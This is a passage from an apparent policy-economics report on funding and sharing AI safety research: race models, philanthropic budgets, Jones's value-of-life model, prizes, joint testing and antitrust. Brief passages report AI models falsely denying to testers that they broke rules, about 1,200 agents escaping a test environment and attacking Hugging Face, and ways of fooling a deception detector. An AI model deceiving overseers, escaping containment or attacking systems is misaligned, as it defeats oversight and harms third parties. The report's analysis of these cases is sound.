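If both rivals are cautious, each loses about 16 points on average. A rival that switches to the powerful system is certain to win, so it loses points only if there is a disaster. If the powerful system has a 20% chance of causing one, a rival that switches loses 20 points on average, so both stay cautious. If research halves that chance, a rival that switches loses only 10 points on average, so both use the powerful system and the chance of disaster rises from 1% to 10%.

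The table gives the chance of disaster for different levels of rivalry and different qualities of safety research.

| Cost of losing | Powerful system at 20% risk | At 10% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 1% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 60 points | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |

When the cost is 30 and the risk is 20%, each rival would also choose the powerful system if it expected the other to. Like the results of Stafford and colleagues, the table assumes that the rivals settle on the safest outcome that neither wants to leave.

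Evidence of danger has the opposite effect from a partial fix. Suppose both rivals, with 30 points to lose, believed the powerful system's risk was 10%, and a test showed it was 20%. They could then return to the cautious system, which would cut the chance of disaster to 1%.

### How often safety research backfires

Safety research can backfire only if rivals gain a lot by taking risks, but they need not be desperate to win. If the powerful system in the example beat a cautious one only 60% of the time, both rivals would stay cautious even at a 10% risk, and the research would do no harm.

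Safety research can backfire only if there is some rivalry, because nobody accepts a 10% chance of disaster to avoid a harmless loss. But bitter rivals would have used the powerful system anyway, so making it safer helps. In the table, research that halves the risk backfires when losing leaves a rival 30 points worse off, and works when it leaves them 60 points worse off. Stafford and colleagues likewise found that safety advances backfire more readily between less hostile states, which are more cautious to begin with and so have more room to become less careful. Less hostility is still better overall, because in their model it never increases the chance of disaster.

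Modeling Cooperation drew a more optimistic conclusion about practice from a related model. Its *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes an interactive tool, built with Robert Trager, for exploring how developers trade safety for performance. People who wear seat belts or bicycle helmets may take a few more risks, but they usually keep most of the added protection. Competition can make AI developers give up much more of the added safety, and sometimes all of it. But total risk rises only if the safety improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely outside the model.

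It also notes that safety improvements always help when developers are already pushing performance as far as they practically can, because they can't offset the gain by building a more powerful system. So a new safety method may do the most good among careless companies, while a small improvement could tempt careful ones to push performance further.

Real developers fit neither description neatly. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to keep their models from helping with biological weapons. These safeguards protected the public from the models the companies released, but they may also have made the companies willing to release those models. The net effect depends on how well the safeguards work and on what the companies would have done without them.

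Risk compensation weakens the argument for more funding even when it offsets only part of the gain. In the model of five developers, the public gained $3 for every dollar that developers gained, and the best level of spending was 12 times the actual level when half of each result leaked. If bolder releases offset half of the public's gain, the best level would be 7.5 times the actual level, which is still a large shortfall. The best level would fall to zero only if the public lost a dollar for every dollar that developers gained.

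### What rival states could share

Governments worry more about whether a safety method helps a rival than about whether it helps everyone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists four dangers of joint research. Such research could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. The paper gives RLHF as an example of safety research that also improves performance. Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear abilities may draw on secret knowledge about weapons, which joint work could reveal.

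Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research and conclude that two may be particularly suitable for cooperation, namely verification (methods for checking what another party says about its AI systems) and shared protocols. They did not set out to measure the benefits of cooperation in each area, so the research they identify is relatively safe to share but may not be the research that would reduce risk the most.

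Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Much AI safety research is harder to separate from sensitive knowledge because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, some safety measures advance capabilities and others need advanced capabilities to work.

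The effect of helping a rival catch up depends on how far behind and how hostile it is. In the model of two states, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile stays out of the race, but it starts to take risks if help brings it level. A hostile laggard with a usable weapon is already cutting corners, so catching up may reduce the risk by letting it get the same performance more safely. A government would therefore have to judge its rival's intentions correctly to know whether sharing a piece of knowledge would be dangerous or useful.

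A leader might also ask for something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer because each side gains by keeping it. But when winning the race is worth a great deal, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither very large nor very small.

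### Choosing what to share

These models support selective sharing, in which a developer or government decides what to release according to its likely effect on risk. Many results are easy to justify sharing. An account of a training failure, or a test that reveals an unknown danger, gives others a reason for caution. Verification methods work only if other parties can examine them. A safeguard for models that companies already sell is also a good candidate for release, because those companies have decided to take the risk.

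Deciding whether to share safety research is hard when the research only partly fixes a system that developers are still holding back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share such work until it makes the technology much safer. Researchers could also focus on making a less powerful version safe, so that competitors have a reason to choose it instead.

Waiting to share a safeguard leaves risk higher than it needs to be if developers would release their systems anyway. Suppose the safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% in that case. If developers would otherwise have held back, it would lead them to release and raise the chance from 0.1% to 1%. Sharing the safeguard then reduces risk on average if the probability that they would release regardless is above about 47%. Someone who thinks commercial pressure makes release nearly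 certain should share it.

Developers need to be more selective about sharing test results than failure reports, because the same result can warn of a danger and show rivals how close the race is. A developer could give the full results to an outside auditor and publish only whether the model stayed within a safety limit. Customers could then check the developer's claims, and competitors would learn less. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can damage trust between rivals and make it harder for them to agree to slow down.

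Selective sharing also gives developers an excuse to withhold research for commercial reasons. A company that keeps a method to itself may fear that publishing it would speed up the AI race, or it may only want to protect its lead, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. The excuse is least plausible for failure reports and evidence of danger, which rarely make a rival's product much better.

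## How much safety research is funded and how much would be optimal

AI safety research is underfunded if the next dollar spent on it would bring society more than a dollar of benefit.

Arguments about funding often rely on safety's share of AI spending. The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources*, for example, lists a spending ratio of 1 to 10,000 as a "severe" gap. But a small share may be enough, just as a city may spend enough on testing its drinking water with a thousandth of its budget if twice as many tests would find nothing new. Safety's share of all AI papers has the same weakness, and it also omits research that companies don't publish.

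Spending totals are still useful, because funders tend to pay for the most promising projects first. A field that gets $50 million a year probably has more good projects left to fund than it would with $2 billion.

### What philanthropists give

Spending on reducing AI risk used to be very small. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on it in 2020. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post by the pseudonymous Impatient_Longtermist (2025), put the figure for 2024 at just over $100 million. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The 2024 figure is too low on a broad definition, because one foundation alone committed $168 million that year.

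The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $351 million in 2025 and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

These figures cover technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training programmes and events, so not all of the money pays for research. Some of the largest grants last several years. Redwood Research, for example, will receive more than $70 million over two years. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

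Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, compiles estimates for the main philanthropic funders. Manifund is itself a platform for giving to AI safety projects. The table is in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main weakness of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 2025 includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general and leaves out unpublished grants |
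| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate for a programme that also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | The 2026 target comes from a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit that includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | A target, partly for work on governance |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommended grants, some of which may change |
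| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Shares donors with other funders in the table |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | The fund publishes no yearly totals |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mostly extrapolations |

The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums count some money twice, because several of these funders give to one another. They also mix commitments with payments. By late September 2026, for example, the OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes but had paid out about $200 million.

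Most of the increase comes from existing funders. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, so a single foundation comes close to being one of Olson's "privileged groups". This weakens the claim that nobody will pay for safety research, but makes the supply depend heavily on the judgement and wealth of two donors.

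### Governments, companies and people

Public programmes for safety research are much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project fund with just over £15 million (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the fund had about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). It has awarded this money to more than 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each on average. Philanthropists also contributed, so adding the whole fund to the table would count some money twice.

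The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes a separate British programme that awarded 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and other systems society relies on. In the United States, the government agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per project for a year of research on interpretability, control and related problems.

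Larger sums labelled "AI security" often pay for work other than AI safety research. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports a plan that includes £70 million for a centre dealing with software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national "cyber shield". Better defences against hacking may reduce the harm that AI does, but counting the £415 million as funding for AI safety research would overstate the total.

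None of these totals includes what developers spend on their own safety teams, which could be a large share of all spending on safety research. When OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, it argued that developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power (Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). Even if every developer published a figure for its safety spending, that figure might include work on human feedback that mainly helps to sell chatbots.

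Headcounts are also incomplete. *Safety Research & Resources* gives about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people working on governance in 2025, with the total growing by about 25% a year. The count covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. At that rate, the total would be about 1,400 in 2026. If that included everyone the philanthropists pay, their funding would come to $1.3 million per person. More likely, a good deal of the money pays for computing power, work in later years, or people the count misses.

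### Jones on the value of lower risk

These figures show how much funders spend but don't measure what the next dollar would achieve. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) is the best-known attempt to work out how much spending is worthwhile. Jones models existential risk as the risk of human extinction.

One analysis starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Many AI researchers think advanced AI is at least as dangerous.

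American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, based on what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per person of about $85,000.

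In the model, a typical American divides income between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk, x. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person keeps spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra chance of survival that the dollar could buy:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

On the left is the value of another dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much another dollar reduces the risk, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β reduces that value because it lies in the future. Jones rearranges this into a formula for the share of income to spend, s:

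s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the risk, v is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones sets δ at 1% and η at 0.01. He sets v at 180 because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The product of the three is 1.8%, or roughly $560 billion a year for the United States.

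This shortcut treats η as a fixed number, but η should depend on how much people already spend. The full model therefore uses a curve with diminishing returns:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove only a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. In his main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%.

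| What changes from the main case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Each life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
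| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective spending can reduce the optimal amount to spend, because less money then achieves most of the benefit. All the cases except the last are selfish, meaning the person cares only about surviving.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not give the exact right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

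### Ten years of spending

The percentages from the full model seem too high given its assumptions. In the main case, a person with an income of $85,000 pays 15.8% of it for ten years, or about $134,000 in total. In return, the risk of extinction falls by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 to a selfish person, who would be paying about four times that much.

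The cause appears to be the length of the period. The March 2025 version of the paper measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it compares that value with ten years of spending counted as if it were only one year's. A simpler calculation with Jones's figures gives the same result. He estimates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that risk, a benefit worth 30% of a year's GDP, so on these assumptions the best amount to spend is nothing.

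Counting all ten years of spending lowers the optimal share of GDP as much as making the risk ten times smaller would. The optimal share would therefore be 15.8% if the initial risk were 10%, and 8.3% if it were 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepted those estimates for the next ten years could still justify very large spending, although the survey questions were not limited to that period.

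With the same correction, the shortcut's estimate falls from 1.8% to about 0.18% of GDP, or $56 billion a year. That is still some 30 times what the philanthropists in the table expect to give in 2026. The estimate stays positive because the shortcut assumes that a 1% rise in spending always reduces the risk by the same proportion, which makes the first few dollars extremely effective. The full model's curve assumes that they are much less effective, and nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

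An extra $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 3.4 million, because the lives of about 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, are worth $3.4 quadrillion. On Jones's curve, the first $1 billion lowers the chance by about 1 in 9 million, which is not enough. If it lowered the chance by three times as much, perhaps because the best research is cheap, it would just pay for itself.

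Extinction would also kill people outside the United States. If Americans valued a foreign life at a fifth of an American one, the $1 billion would have to lower the risk by only about 1 in 19 million to be worth spending, and it would meet that threshold even on Jones's curve. The value of life therefore still gives a strong argument for spending more, despite the problem with the percentages. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the interests of future generations.

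But all these calculations measure what lower risk is worth to society, not the size of knowledge spillovers. They would give the same answer if one developer did all the research and kept it secret, as long as the risk fell by the same amount. They also cover every way of reducing the risk, including regulation, better defences and slower releases as well as research. Covid's cost to the United States, for example, came mainly from people no longer working and shopping, rather than from spending anything like 4% of GDP on vaccine research. A large figure for risk reduction could therefore be right even if the best research budget were modest.

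### Foreign aid and cheaper ways to save lives

A later extension of Jones's model adds concern for strangers. In it, a typical person divides income between consumption, AI safety and aid that saves lives abroad. The amount countries spend on such aid roughly indicates how much their citizens value a stranger's life. Preventing extinction would save about 8 billion strangers, so to be consistent, they would have to spend more on AI safety too. This raises optimal spending on AI safety from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%.

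The increase is more informative than the 4% itself, because the 4% is based on Jones's uncorrected 1.8%. The inference from aid budgets is also uncertain. The extension counts only aid meant to save lives, but governments may give even that partly for diplomatic reasons. Governments can also see whether a vaccination programme worked, which they cannot do for research meant to prevent a disaster that might never have happened.

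A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post asked why anyone should pay up to $10 million to save a life through AI safety when good charities can save one in a poor country for about $5,000. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing policymakers in the terms they already use, not comparing causes for donors. The $10 million is the value a government places on a life, not the cost of saving one.

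The objection still matters to a donor who values all lives equally. If saving a life costs $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To match that, $1 billion of safety research would have to lower the chance of losing all 8 billion people by 1 in 40,000. That is about 85 times the reduction that would justify the spending to an American government that counted only American lives. Safety research could therefore be underfunded by a government's standards but still not be a donor's best option, unless the donor also counts future generations.

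### What another dollar would buy now

Projects that funders turn down provide some evidence about the value of additional funding. In 2026, a small initiative called grantmaking.ai distributed $1 million among 33 projects, according to Manifund. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, nearly three times as many as it funded. But other funders may have supported some of the rest, and an endorsement is only a reviewer's guess that a project is worth its cost.

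The largest funder seems to be limited more by staff time than by money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, claims that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year. Scott Alexander, a writer who has helped another fund choose grants, was puzzled by this and named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well.

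The staff member replied that good groups can go without money for several reasons. Some want to rely less on a single funder, and others are waiting for the foundation to look at them. Still others could use extra money well, but Coefficient Giving has better uses for it.

This last group fits the definition of underprovision. But a foundation with a fixed budget should always turn down some worthwhile projects in favour of better ones, and it may be right to save money for later. Coefficient Giving, though, thinks money is worth more spent now than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

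A shortage of researchers could also reduce how much research an extra dollar buys. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to raise salaries to compete for talented people. If a group pays $300,000 instead of $200,000 for a researcher it would have employed anyway, the extra $100,000 buys no research, but it buys a good deal of research if the higher salary persuades an engineer to leave a capabilities team. Goolsbee's finding that research funding partly goes into higher pay suggests that both happen.

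Over a few years, money can also increase the number of researchers. By November 2026, the training organisation BlueDot Impact had spent about $5.7 million on 95 career transition grants, roughly $60,000 each, to help people move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. The benefits take time to appear, so a low return on this year's research budget does not mean the field could never use more money.

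Much more money may arrive soon. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that new philanthropic assets could support between $37 billion and $100 billion of giving a year, only part of which would go to AI safety. Just 5% of the lower figure would match the 2026 total in the table. The case for more funding would then depend on whether people can start enough good projects and whether the grants pay for work that companies would have done anyway.

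### What researchers say

In 2023, roughly 70% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues said that safety research should have a higher priority. These researchers know the subject better than most people, and many of them work on capabilities and would gain nothing from a larger safety budget. Their answers are some evidence that too little research went to safety at the time.

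The survey cannot show how far funding was from the optimal level. Someone who wants spending to rise by 10% and someone who wants it to rise a hundredfold could give the same answer. Respondents may also have taken "priority" to mean attention from good researchers, not money. The question did not ask what they would give up, and people readily agree that a worthwhile thing should have more priority when they don't have to sacrifice anything for it. Philanthropic funding has also grown several times over since 2023, so the same people might answer differently now.

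It would be more useful to ask researchers what they expect a specific amount, such as another $100 million, to achieve and which projects it should fund. Comparing their predictions with the results a few years later would show how much weight to give such opinions.

### If AI systems do the research

AI systems that can do research would change the supply of safety research more than most grants could. The post about grantmakers says that many employees of leading AI companies expect AI to automate all AI research and development within a year or two. That may be too optimistic, but even partial automation would lower the cost of some safety projects, such as running thousands of tests or looking for patterns inside a model.

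Cheaper research does not by itself close the funding gap. In the model of five developers, halving the cost of research makes everyone safer because the same money buys twice as much research, but it changes neither the amount each developer spends nor the optimal amount.

Automation would ease the shortage of specialists, since a laboratory can buy computing power faster than it can train people. Coefficient Giving already supports larger computing budgets, and Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. People would still have to choose the questions and check the answers. Checking is probably easier in capabilities research, where researchers can measure whether a program runs faster, than in safety research on whether a model is hiding something. If so, automation would lower the cost of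 capabilities research more than that of safety research.

Outside researchers might also lack access to the best AI model for automating research. Suppose a safety project costs $500,000 with human staff and $100,000 with that model. A university team with $5 million can do 10 projects without the model and 50 with it. If the developer uses the model only internally for the first six months, its own safety team benefits from the lower cost immediately, while the university has to wait. The developer may do more safety research than before, but it also chooses the questions, and it has little reason to choose those that matter mainly to the public.

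## Ways to raise the supply of safety research

The university team in the last example lacked both money and access to the developer's best model. A grant could supply the money, but access would require a law or an agreement with the developer. The remedies below also correct different failures, and a remedy aimed at the wrong failure can waste money or even reduce the amount of research.

### Grants that add to private research

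Grants from governments and philanthropists can pay for research that protects people who are not customers of any AI company. The main weakness of these grants is that they can crowd out private spending.

Studies of an American programme that gives research grants to small companies found mixed results. Scott Wallsten concluded in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (2000) that companies cut their own research spending by a dollar for every dollar they received. Sabrina Howell, in *Financing Innovation* (2017), compared energy companies that narrowly won a grant with companies that narrowly missed one. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, probably because it paid for a prototype that investors could judge. A later grant of $1 million did little. Grants therefore seem most likely to add research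 when the recipient could not have started the work without them.

The four invented projects in the earlier table show how a funder might choose. The filter for weapons requests would cost $20 million and earn its developer $12 million in sales and avoided damages, so a grant of just over $8 million would persuade the developer to build it. Rivals and the public would then gain $210 million. The same grant for reducing false answers would not change the developer's decision, because the developer already expects to earn $65 million from that project.

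A developer knows better than the funder how much it stands to gain, and it has a reason to understate that gain. If it claimed that the filter would earn only $2 million, the funder might pay $18 million and have $10 million less for other work. Funders can look for signs that companies expect to gain, such as hiring people to work on a subject or advertising progress on it to customers. They can also pay outsiders for work that companies have little reason to do, such as repeating a rival's published safety tests.

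### Prizes, patent buyouts and purchase commitments

A prize pays for a result rather than for effort. In 1714, the British government offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. It did not need to know in advance who would succeed, and it could check a claim by sending the invention on a voyage to a port with a known position.

Suppose a prize of $30 million for a safety method attracts teams that each spend $4 million and have an independent 20% chance of success. If several succeed, the judges choose one at random. With five teams, each wins $4.03 million on average, just enough to cover its costs. A sixth team would lower that average to $3.69 million, so it stays out. The funder pays about $20 million on average, the same as five grants would cost, but it pays nothing if every team fails. It also needs fewer staff to choose recipients, which matters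 when the largest philanthropic funder is short of staff. But a university team without $4 million to spend in advance cannot compete.

Michael Kremer proposed a way to reward inventors without leaving them a monopoly in *Patent Buyouts* (1998). One of his examples is the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph. The French government bought the rights in 1839 and let people use the process freely, and it spread quickly. Kremer's difficulty was how a government could know what to pay. His answer was an auction:

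1. The government invites sealed bids for a patent whose owner is willing to sell.
2. It uses the bids to estimate the patent's private value, then multiplies this by a fixed markup, because inventions are usually worth more to society than to their owners.
3. It offers the owner that sum and usually lets everyone use the invention for free.
4. In a few cases, chosen at random, it sells the patent to the highest bidder instead, so that bidders have a reason to bid seriously.

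For AI safety, the bids would be a poor measure of the benefit to the public. Suppose they matched what each of the four invented projects would earn its developer, and the markup was 3. The government would pay $36 million for the weapons filter, enough to get it built. It would also pay $195 million for the work on false answers, which the developer would have done anyway. Developers also keep many methods secret instead of patenting them, and bidders cannot value a secret without seeing it. A buyout also makes a method free for everyone to use, which may be unwise for a partial fix that would tempt developers to release a dangerous system.

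In an advance purchase commitment, funders promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, at an agreed price, if it meets a specification. The best-known example is a $1.5 billion commitment in 2009 to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that companies developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children received them, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But some of these vaccines were already late in development, so the case is better evidence about getting a product to people than about encouraging research that is still far from producing one.

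Prizes and purchase commitments need a test that a useless product would fail. A government could specify a device that detects tampering with AI chips and hire experts to try to defeat it. A method for detecting deceptive models is much harder to specify. Suppose a contract requires the method to catch 95% of lies told by models that the judges have trained to lie. A team might meet that target by recognising traces of the judges' training, and its method would then miss a model that had learned to lie in some other way. The judges could keep some test models secret and hold back half the payment until other researchers had spent a year trying to fool the winning method. But when nobody knows what a good test would look like, a grant is the better choice, perhaps for research on how to design one.

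### Joint research and shared testing

Joint research addresses the knowledge spillover, though d'Aspremont and Jacquemin showed that it increases research only when enough knowledge leaks.

Fourteen American chip companies formed the research consortium Sematech in 1987, and the government paid about half of its budget. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in *High-tech R&D Subsidies* (1996) that members then cut their total research spending by about 9%. They thought this was probably because members stopped duplicating one another's work. A successful consortium on AI safety might likewise reduce reported spending while leaving each member better informed.

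The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The forum has helped its members exchange some information, but they do not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any start-ups.

Cooperation among the three leading American developers increased in 2026. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He did not say how much research this involved.

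OpenAI and Anthropic also began negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, according to Mint, citing The Information. Each company would send requests to the other's commercial models to look for dangerous behaviour, and neither would keep the other's data. A rival makes a good tester because it has skilled staff and no reason to flatter the product. In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic's models were reportedly more likely to falsely deny to testers that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with harmful requests.

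But the agreement would cover only models already on sale. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, roughly 95% of the agents were running an internal research model. Tests limited to models on sale would not have covered that model.

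### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether the agreement did harm. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Developers run a fairly small legal risk if they share a warning about a dangerous flaw, but a larger one if they agree to delay their next models, because customers lose the chance to choose whichever company moves fastest.

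Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a narrow antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) instead describes AI companies requesting a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for a waiver for its work with Anthropic and Google. Some of this disagreement may arise because sharing findings carries different legal risks from jointly slowing development.

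Supporters of an exemption argue that legal uncertainty stops useful conversations. The Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article in Just Security adds that government agencies often take months to answer a request for legal advice, which is too slow when researchers have just found a flaw. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The article's writers, who work with an institute that contributed to the proposed exemption, acknowledge that commercial and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

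Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced an antitrust exemption in July 2026. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies share information and help one another reduce specified dangers, including weapons, theft by hostile states and loss of human control over AI. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first told the Justice Department which danger they were addressing. A company accused of breaking antitrust law would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. Even then, a court could stop an agreement if the government showed that the agreement would probably increase overall risk.

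The bill's scope suits safety research because it covers rare disasters, where private incentives are weakest, and leaves out ordinary product reliability. But the bill keeps notices of planned delays from the public, so a smaller company might not be able to see the terms of an agreement that affected it. Its bans on conduct such as boycotts and dividing up markets apply only to sharing information and assistance, so the main protection for delays is the requirement that companies act for security.

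Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that an exemption would let the leading companies set the rules for everyone else. Suppose the five largest developers agree that no model should go on sale until it passes a test that costs $20 million. That is 0.4% of yearly revenue for a company with revenue of $5 billion, but 40% for one with $50 million. The newsletter AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can reach the market. This could happen even if everyone involved wanted safer models.

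Antitrust officials from both parties were sceptical too. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said asking for both regulation and an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said real safety work needed no exemption because it was already legal. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request a ruse.

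Official guidance on what companies may do has more support than a formal antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected experts' views in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One expert pointed to a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding, although the engineers had said the rule protected public safety. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, however. In 2014, the agencies said antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but Congress still passed a law the next year to remove the remaining doubt.

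By September, the sponsors had got the Banks–Schiff exemption into the annual defence bill, according to an unnamed source in Claims Journal. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported that senators had secured it earlier in the year. Congress was still arguing over the bill's contents on 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the exemption was not yet law.

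The case for legal protection is strongest for sharing failure reports, tests and warnings, because such sharing rarely restricts what anyone can buy. Clear guidance might be enough for these. An agreement to delay models restricts competition more and does not itself produce safety research, though it may give researchers more time.

### Three Mile Island and shared reputation

The nuclear industry had a similar problem with unshared warnings. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly reduced the emergency cooling. They recovered before there was serious damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but it did not do so in time. On 28 March 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor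 core melted.

The accident released little radiation, but it damaged the reputation of every company that owned a nuclear plant. The federal regulator stopped licensing new reactors for about a year. Joseph Rees called his history of what followed *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because each company now depended on the worst-run plant in the country.

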